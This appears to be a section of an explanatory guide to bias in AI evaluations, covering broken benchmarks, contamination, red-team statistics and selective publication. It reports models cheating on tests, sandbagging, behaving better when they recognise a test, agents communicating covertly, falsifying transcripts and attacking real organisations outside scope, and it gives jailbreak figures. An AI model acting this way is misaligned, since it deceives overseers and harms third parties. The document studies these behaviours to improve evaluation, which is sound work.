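Coding benchmarks have a related weakness, because automatic tests take the place of the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task, for example, is to add support for a Python feature, but its tests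 fail any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are naturally more common among those tasks than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%. Auditing failures also finds mainly the faults that lower scores. Tests weak enough to accept broken code would be among the tasks that o3 passed, which OpenAI did not audit.

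OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers counted 249. This time, some faults would lower scores and others would raise them. Some tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions, while others had tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged such lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review put that share at 4.1%. Both counts of broken tasks may be too low, because the engineers examined only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged.

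Models can pass some of the tasks that the engineers called broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the engineers found faults in all but 482 tasks. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks they called broken. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the original solution, or passed a weak test with an incomplete solution. So a reader cannot correct a score by dividing it by the share of sound tasks.

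Regrading the same answers with the corrected key or tests is the better check. Where that isn't possible, someone can audit a random sample of tasks, including ones that models passed, and count how many verdicts change from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

### Test items in the training data

If a model's training data contained the test items, its score partly reflects memory. This raises the score, and it can affect models from every developer that trains on the same public text, though not equally.

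For each SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get three other models to reveal what they remembered of the task. The targets were versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the solution and could have given it away, so a second model checked for this.

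This shows that the models had seen some items, but not how many points this added to their scores. A better clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen over the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well.

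An overly strict test fails a correct solution that a model worked out itself but passes a memorized one. Memorization and faulty tests therefore don't simply cancel out, and together they favor the model with the most exposure to the answers.

Keeping the test items private reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers therefore have reason to ask for OpenAI's scores on the rest, though access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from a project's record of past changes.

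The standard way to check for contamination is to test the model on new items. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test, so memory of the old items can't explain its whole lead.

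But a drop on fresh items is not itself a measure of contamination, because the new items may simply be harder. A second model, B, whose training ended before either set appeared, can show how much harder they are:

Contamination of A ≈ (A's old score − A's fresh score) − (B's old score − B's fresh score)

Suppose model A's score falls from 90% to 70% on the new items, and model B's from 60% to 55%. The new items' extra difficulty accounts for about 5 points of A's drop, and contamination for the other 15. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, which becomes doubtful when one of them is near 0% or 100%.

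### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

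METR then calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The attempts were the same in every row. Changing the scoring rule from failure to success multiplies the estimate by at least 24, while the top of the standard interval is 3.5 times its central estimate. A reader who saw just "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would rule out a horizon of 270 hours. The interval accounts for chance variation in METR's tasks and attempts, but it is calculated with the scoring rule held fixed.

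If METR caught all the cheating, the outer rows are rough bounds. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be false, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon. Undetected cheating would make even the lowest figure too high.

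METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable, but it means METR's overall judgement and OpenAI's benchmark table should not count as two independent sources.

Comparing models does not remove this error, because some models cheat more than others. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. One check is to close the loophole, or explicitly forbid it, and rerun the affected tasks to see whether the model can succeed without cheating.

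### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, alignment results will look too good. Let a be the share of test runs in which it does, h₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and h₀ its rate in the others:

Measured rate = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

In ordinary use there is no test to recognise, so the misbehaviour rate should be closer to h₀, the rate when the model does not recognise a test. Suppose that testers measure 2% and that the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then h₀ is 2.4% if a, the share of tests it recognises, is 16%, 3.5% if a is 43%, and 20% if a is 90%. Moderate awareness therefore changes the conclusion little, but near-constant awareness makes the measured rate almost useless.

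Testers usually estimate a by counting how often the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model could have recognised fewer tests or just written down its suspicions less often. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously for later models. In one set of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that Astra habitually hides things, only that it can control its reasoning when asked. But that ability makes counting written remarks a less reliable way to measure a, so the count is best treated as a lower limit.

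The problem seems to be growing. According to OpenAI's system card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had already added a warning to its change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should interpret that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

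For the same reason, better alignment scores may be only weak evidence that a model behaves better, unless something else rules out concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. If a future model showed far fewer such problems, METR would partly worry that it had learned to evade detection.

The best way to measure this effect is to reduce the model's recognition that it is being tested while keeping the scenarios the same. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of tests. Researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved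 more in some scenarios, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. So awareness explained part, but not all, of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5's alignment scores. Suppressing internal patterns may have side effects, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be less informative, because the scenarios that look fake may also differ in how tempting the misbehaviour is.

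A model that recognises a test can also lower its capability score by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Financial Express reports that OpenAI found examples when testing GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects that sandbagging also explains why OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed less progress than Sequitur's. This is possible, but Sequitur's simulated laboratory was also a test, and he does not explain why the model would have held back only in OpenAI's. The two organisations also measured different skills, which could explain the gap without sandbagging.

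Both effects make a model look safer than it is, since one hides bad behaviour and the other hides dangerous skills. So a reader should not treat "low capability" and "good behaviour" in the same system card as independent evidence that the model is safe. Testers can check for sandbagging by putting the same questions inside what looks like routine work and seeing whether the score rises.

### Testers who get too little out of the model

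Even a model that tries its best will score too low on capability evaluations if the tester gives it a poor harness, too little time or a low effort setting. This error is likely in the first days, when outside testers have had little practice with the model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, which shows how large the error can be, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers have no access to the harness behind the higher score.

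Fixed limits can have the same effect. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI forces a model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and limits each of its Python calculations to 30 seconds. These limits are the same for all models, but they lower the scores most for models that would have made good use of more tokens or time.

Developers choose effort settings for different purposes. In an update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and runs safety tests such as those for disallowed content at the lowest setting, which represents most use. Both choices are sensible, but the capability scores and harm rates then describe the model at different effort settings. The results don't directly measure how often the model causes harm at maximum effort.

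To check for this error, a tester can raise the budget in steps. If doubling it still adds several points, the reported score is a lower limit. If the score has stayed flat over the last few doublings, raising the budget further would probably not help, though a better harness still might.

### Early and released checkpoints

When several testers had early access, they may all have tested a checkpoint that the public never used. The direction of this error is hard to guess. Developers usually keep improving a model's skills until release, so early capability scores tend to be too low. But early safety tests can overstate a model's vulnerability if the developer strengthens its safeguards before release. For example, OpenAI adjusted the refusals of its GPT-6.2 models after it noticed that they had become easier to circumvent, so attacks that worked before the adjustment may fail on the released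 models.

Even a direct comparison can leave the size of a difference uncertain. On one of AISI's simulated networks, an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but if the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A rough 95% interval for the improvement runs from −12 to +72 percentage points.

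So the runs don't show whether the checkpoint mattered. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few outsiders will do that when each run costs hundreds of dollars. Running both checkpoints on a large set of short tasks is cheaper and gives a more precise comparison, but it may miss a change that affects only long tasks.

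### Change one factor and measure the shift

The best checks above each change one shared factor, keep everything else the same, and use the shift in the score to estimate the bias.

Suppose that ten early scores all depend on one AI grader. People regrade 200 of the answers. The AI passed 136 of them (68%) and the people pass 122 (61%). The two disagree on 22 answers, of which only the AI passed 18 and only the people passed 4. The estimated bias and its standard error are:

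Shift = (18 − 4) / 200 = 7 points
SE = √(18 + 4 − 14²/200) / 200 = 2.3 points

Grading the same answers twice makes this estimate precise. With two separate samples of 200 answers, the standard error would be 4.8 points. If the other scores come from similar answers, the reader should lower all ten by about 7 points. All ten scores share the remaining uncertainty of 2.3 points, so a combined estimate needs a separate term for it.

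The shift is the difference between two settings, and it equals the bias only if the new setting has no error. Replacing a frontier-model grader with another frontier model might produce no shift, because both could be lenient toward the same answers. The replacement should therefore have as little in common with the original as possible, for example human graders rather than another model, or new questions rather than reworded versions of the original ones.

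Sometimes the right setting depends on who is using the model. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a simulated target outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express reports that the behaviour fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope. Only the wording had changed, so the original rate depends heavily on how the instructions were written. Which rate is more relevant to a company depends on how carefully it writes its own instructions.

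A shift measured on one model may not apply to another. Changing the ARC-AGI-3 harness added 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 43 for Sol. It is worth measuring the shift on at least two models before using it to correct a comparison between them. When factors interact, as memory and strict tests do on SWE-bench Verified, changing each one alone will not show their joint effect.

Many readers can't run any of these tests, but they can still work out how large a bias would have to be to change their decision. Suppose a decision depends on whether a model is right more than half the time, and several AI-graded tests put its accuracy at 64%. If the graders reject 5% of right answers, they would have to accept a third of wrong ones for the true figure to be 50%. A reader who has seen such graders accept about a tenth of wrong answers can set grader error aside as an explanation and look at the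 harness next.

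## Weigh red-team findings and clean red-team reports

When a red team finds a failure, it shows that the model can fail in that way, at least under the test conditions. A clean report, in which the team found nothing, makes frequent failures unlikely but is only weak evidence against rare ones. How reassuring the report is depends on how many separate attempts the team made and whether those attempts would have exposed a failure if it existed.

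### What a clean run of prompts rules out

Suppose testers send a model n unrelated prompts and every reply is harmless. If the model gives a harmful reply to a share p of such prompts, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To compare a higher harm rate p₁ with a lower one p₀, divide one probability by the other:

Likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The further the ratio is below 1, the more strongly the run supports the lower rate. Kaur, in a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, applies the formula to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

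| Harm rates compared | Ratio for 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |

A reader who initially gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower it to 7% in the first row but only to 49% in the last, so the same 520 prompts provide strong evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one.

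Often a reader just wants to know the highest harm rate that a clean run leaves plausible. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so one sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and takes logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 clean prompts, the limit is about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a clean run on it gives a limit of about 1 in 700.

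If the grader catches only a share s of harmful replies, the limit rises to about 3/(sn). With s = 70%, 520 clean prompts rule out only rates above about 1 in 122. Testers can estimate s by mixing known harmful replies into the set to be graded.

Small runs are enough when failures are common. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the requests were unrelated, ten refusals in a row would be about 80 times as likely from Astra as from Sol.

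### One failure can be good news

With k harmful replies among n prompts, the formula becomes:

Likelihood ratio = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

One harmful reply in 520 is 1.54 times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, so it favours the higher rate slightly more than a clean run favours the lower one. Kaur points out that for more common harms, where the higher of the two rates exceeds about 1 in 750, a clean run of 520 is stronger evidence than a single failure.

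The sums are right, but both the clean run and the one failure in 520 prompts favour the lower failure rate. The comparison is easy to misread as a clean run outweighing a failure that favours the higher rate. For one failure in 520, the likelihood ratio of a 1 in 100 rate to a 1 in 200 rate is 0.15, because a model with the higher rate would have failed about five times. When the lower rate is half the higher one, one failure in 520 favours the lower rate whenever the higher rate is above about 1 in 375.

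### Related prompts weaken a clean run

Many test sets contain rewordings of a few basic requests, which add little information, as with benchmark questions from one template.

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such data, in which each group of related prompts has its own harm rate and these rates vary around an average p. For a group of m prompts with intraclass correlation ρ, the chance that every reply is harmless is the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of:

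[(1 − p)(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [(1 − ρ) + jρ]

The table applies this to 520 prompts made up of 52 requests in ten versions each.

| Correlation within a group | Ratio, 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | Highest plausible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1 in 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1 in 122 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1 in 51 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1 in 18 |

A correlation of 0.5 is enough to turn strong evidence into weak evidence. Replacing n with the effective sample size discounts the evidence too much here. At a correlation of 0.1, it gives a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.16, so this shortcut is better for rough checks.

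### Decide what counts as one trial

All these formulas require a count of independent trials, which is often not the number of prompts. An expert red-teamer chooses each prompt based on the last reply, so Kaur argues that a hundred such prompts make up one trial, which she calls a campaign. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

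If the expert's hundred prompts were separate trials, finding nothing would put an upper limit of about 3% on the harm rate. If they count as one campaign, finding nothing rules out only a campaign success rate above 95%. Five clean campaigns lower that limit to 45%.

Even in a fixed test, the unit being counted can be unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a reply judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad reply was enough for a prompt to count, there were between 4 and 20 bad replies, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per reply. The card does not give the rate per reply, which is closer to what users want to know because they receive individual replies.

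Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse break in 1.4% of single attempts. That rate alone doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 of them. If the safeguards instead always fail on a few requests and never on the rest, repeating a blocked request would achieve nothing.

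A clean result on one kind of test also doesn't carry over to another. Cisco, the networking company, attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent with single prompts to nearly 25% in conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. The rate fell for Amazon's Nova models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational rate of all, about 8%. So readers can't estimate a model's conversational rate by adding a fixed amount to its single-prompt rate, and the two tests rank the models differently.

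Cisco's own sample also looks smaller when counted in conversations instead of attacks. Its nearly 7,000 conversational attacks took place in about 1,400 conversations, or roughly 93 per model if Cisco divided them evenly. The 95% margin of error on GPT-5.4's 25% is about ±9 points when calculated from conversations, compared with ±4 if every attack is treated as separate.

### Try the search on a model known to have the fault

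For a campaign, the harm rate per prompt matters less than how differently the search performs on faulty and acceptable models. Let q₁ be the chance that it finds something in a model with the fault, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable model. A search can "succeed" on an acceptable model through a grading mistake, or by finding a weakness too minor to matter. Then:

Ratio for a finding = q₁ / q₀
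Ratio for a clean report = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

The rates in the first two rows below are Kaur's illustrations. The third row adds a search that rarely succeeds but hardly ever raises a false alarm.

| Success on faulty models | Success on acceptable models | Ratio for a finding | Ratio for a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |

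A clean report from the first search is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The second search finds faults 90% of the time, but a success from it is almost uninformative. The third search shows why findings and clean reports from the same team can deserve very different weight.

The UK's AISI may be close to the second row for some questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined. A clean report from AISI would therefore be surprising, and news that it has broken a new model's safeguards is poor evidence that they are worse than other models'. The effort required is more informative, since jailbreaking one of two models released six months apart took AISI 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other.

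To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model that they know has the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often a search succeeds on them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a clean report reflects a safe model or a poor search. Even if a search finds the fault in the control five times out of five, the chance that it misses next time is still 1 in 7, assuming every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The control also overstates how well the search works on the target model if that model recognises tests and hides the fault.

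*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test with built-in positive controls. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tried the same 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 guided by experts, on four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. It found 448 in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

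The successes on Grok and Gemini show that the search works, so the two clean results deserve weight. Apparently 231 of the 249 successful attacks on Gemini were expert-guided, so nearly half of the 500 expert-guided attacks succeeded. The attacks were combinations of about 60 known techniques, so they were far from independent. But even if the 500 were equivalent to only ten independent attacks, a model as weak as Gemini would have had a clean result about 0.2% of the time.

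FAR.AI also estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in the two clean models would cost more than $14,200. If $14,200 is what the search cost, that claim is too strong. If attacks succeed at a steady rate and finding a universal jailbreak costs C on average, the chance of finding none after spending S is e^(−S/C). By the rule of three, spending $14,200 without success rules out only average costs below about $4,700, at 95% confidence. That is still about 80 times the $58 it cost to find one on Grok.

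Other teams did find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the security blog Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found some for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to launch, including a few within hours. AISI had extensive inside information about the safeguards and tested before launch, while FAR.AI published its results almost three weeks after launch. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours for its own automated search, far more than FAR.AI's budget would buy.

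So the two results are compatible. FAR.AI's result shows that Sol resists known techniques much better than Gemini does. It is little evidence of whether a well-informed expert team could break the safeguards, because neither Gemini nor Grok was a control for faults that only such a team would find. A positive control should have a fault about as hard to find as the one the reader is worried about.

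### Clean reports from several teams

Teams that use the same list of attacks will all miss a fault that nothing on the list can trigger. Let s be the chance that the list has this gap, and q the chance that one team finds the fault if it does not. For k teams that otherwise work separately:

Chance that all k miss the fault = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose that s is 10%, q is 80%, and acceptable models always get clean reports. The chance above is then also the likelihood ratio.

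| Clean reports | Ratio with a shared list | Ratio if wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.000003 |

The second report is useful, but reports after the third add almost nothing because the ratio can never fall below s. A reader who initially gave the fault a 50% chance would still give it a 9% chance after ten clean reports. One report from a team with a different list would be more useful than any number of further reports from this list.

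Shared access limits teams in the same way. In 2025, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested OpenAI's systems in partnership with the company. If a developer gives no outside team access to part of a system, outside teams' clean reports are not evidence about that part, even if their methods differ.

### Estimate how many faults nobody found

When two teams find faults, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch on one day and check what share of a later catch is marked.

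Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of A's faults. If it also found half of all the faults there are, its 15 must be half of the total:

Estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 faults, so about five remain. With numbers this small, the estimate is uncertain by roughly 3 or 4 faults either way, even if all the assumptions hold.

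The main assumption is that a fault on A's list was no easier for B to find than any other. Shared methods break it, and so does the mere fact that some faults are easier to find. Suppose a model has 20 easy faults, which each team finds 80% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each team then finds 20 on average:

Easy faults: 20 × 0.8 = 16
Hard faults: 40 × 0.1 = 4

They have 20 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.1² = 13.2 in common, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30, while the true number is 60. This underestimate can occur even if the teams never communicate, and sharing tools makes it worse. The estimate also excludes faults that neither team could find. It is therefore better read as a minimum.

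If the teams divide up the work, the estimate will be too high, because a team testing biology and a team testing cyberattacks will have few findings in common. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one fault. For example, FAR.AI's 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok combine about 60 techniques in different ways, and fixing one safeguard might stop many of them.

### Test runs that influenced one another

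Testers usually assume that separate runs of a model cannot affect each other. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that this can be false.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

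Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would give a rate of perhaps 1% to 4%, but that rate would be a poor prediction for any single agent because the agents recruited one another and shared out the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments traced back to one coordinating agent. Many had also received impossible tasks by mistake, which gave them a common reason to cheat even before they communicated. As evidence of how often agents join such an attack, the 700 are closer to one observation than to 700. Similarly, thousands of clean runs by agents that really were isolated would have been little evidence about agents that could talk to each other.

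The incident also casts doubt on the common practice of reading a transcript to confirm that a run was clean. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test's scope. For example, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, so the share of runs with such an action is 10/122, or 8%, not the 16% that 19/122 would suggest.

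| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 8% is an average of 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for Sol and zero for the rest, so it doesn't describe any one model. It would have been different if AISI had run the models in different proportions.

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around 8% would be 4.5% to 14.4%. But AISI found that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, one of Sol's two actions also depended on another laboratory's agent, because it involved reusing a login token which that agent had left in public. The ten runs may therefore represent only a few separate decisions to break the rules, and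 the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

The conditions also limit what the rate can predict. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The runs still show that these models can act this way unprompted, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

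Testers can guard against such dependence by resetting everything a run could have changed, including outside accounts, before the next run starts. If they didn't do this, it is safer to count the whole batch of runs as one observation.

### When one failure should outweigh many clean reports

How much weight to give a red-team finding against clean reports depends first on the question being asked. Suppose one team sends 520 prompts and gets one harmful reply, which others confirm, and ten more teams each send 520 similar prompts and find nothing. The confirmed reply shows that the model can produce such a reply, and a hundred more clean reports would not change that. Someone choosing between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 should instead combine the results from all eleven teams. One failure in 5,720 prompts is about 9 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. A single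 failure can at most double the odds in favour of the higher rate, and about 1,400 clean prompts cancel that effect.

For a harm that matters even if it happens once, the first question is usually the right one, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds and can share a universal jailbreak with others. A reproduced failure should outweigh any number of clean reports from testers who had less skill, had less access or used a list of attacks that didn't include the successful one. If the clean reports came from searches that readily find this fault in a positive control, the reports do conflict, and the most likely explanations are a different checkpoint, different safeguards or a mistake in the finding.

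Mistakes are common enough that findings must be reproduced. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about five of 520 prompts. Rerunning the grader on the same replies would repeat most of those errors, so a person should check the flagged replies.

Repeating a test doesn't correct a fault in its setup. Mathur reports that the two Astra models solved AISI's simulated network in all 23 completed runs, but a setup error gave them the same head start every time. The results leave little doubt that the models can solve the network from that starting position. Another 23 runs on a corrected network would show whether they can also solve it without the head start.

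Failing to reproduce a finding once is weak evidence against it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, and a report at that stage would have been reassuring. Further analysis led to an attack that worked about half the time. At that rate, a single attempt would fail about half the time, but five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time.

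A reproduced failure is much weaker evidence about the current version once the developer has repaired the fault. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which is a good check that old repairs still work. But the developer has seen those attacks and can train against them. A new search, preferably by the team that found the original fault, is needed to learn whether the repair also stops similar attacks.

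## Correct for which results were chosen for publication

Before announcing scores, a developer chooses which benchmarks to show, which rivals and settings to compare, which prompt to use, which version of the model to submit, and which outsiders to give early access. Each choice can make the model look better even if every published score is accurate.

These selection effects don't require bad intent. An engineer who tries eight prompts and reports the best result may think of this as setting the model up properly, but the score is inflated as much as if the engineer had meant to mislead. The size of the correction therefore depends on how many results there were to choose from.

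### Which benchmarks, rivals and testers

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks recorded, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models.

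So a reader can seldom compare two announcements benchmark by benchmark. Some of the variety has legitimate causes, since an image model and a coding model need different tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were new in 2025. The dataset covers only what developers published, so it can't show how many bad scores they left out. It also excludes system cards, where developers put most of their safety results.

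The choice of which benchmarks to publish can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but their scores on any one benchmark typically differ by 4 points in one direction or the other. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes its best five, its model will lead by an average of 4.9 points on those five. The model may really be better at those five tasks, in which case anyone who reruns the tests will confirm the lead, but that would be no reason to expect the same lead on other tasks.

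For this reason, evidence that published scores are accurate doesn't rule out selection. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with its own runs and found no significant differences. Each comparison could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more, so the average is more informative. The seven scores that came from the developers themselves averaged 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, give or take about 2, so large, routine inflation on this benchmark is unlikely. Larger gaps occur on other tests. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an early Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% on the MMLU test, while outside researchers got 65.2%.

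The choice of rivals and settings can also make a new model appear to lead, and OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 was uneven in this way. A reader can look up each rival's best published score under similar conditions and check whether the developer's table leaves out the strongest rival.

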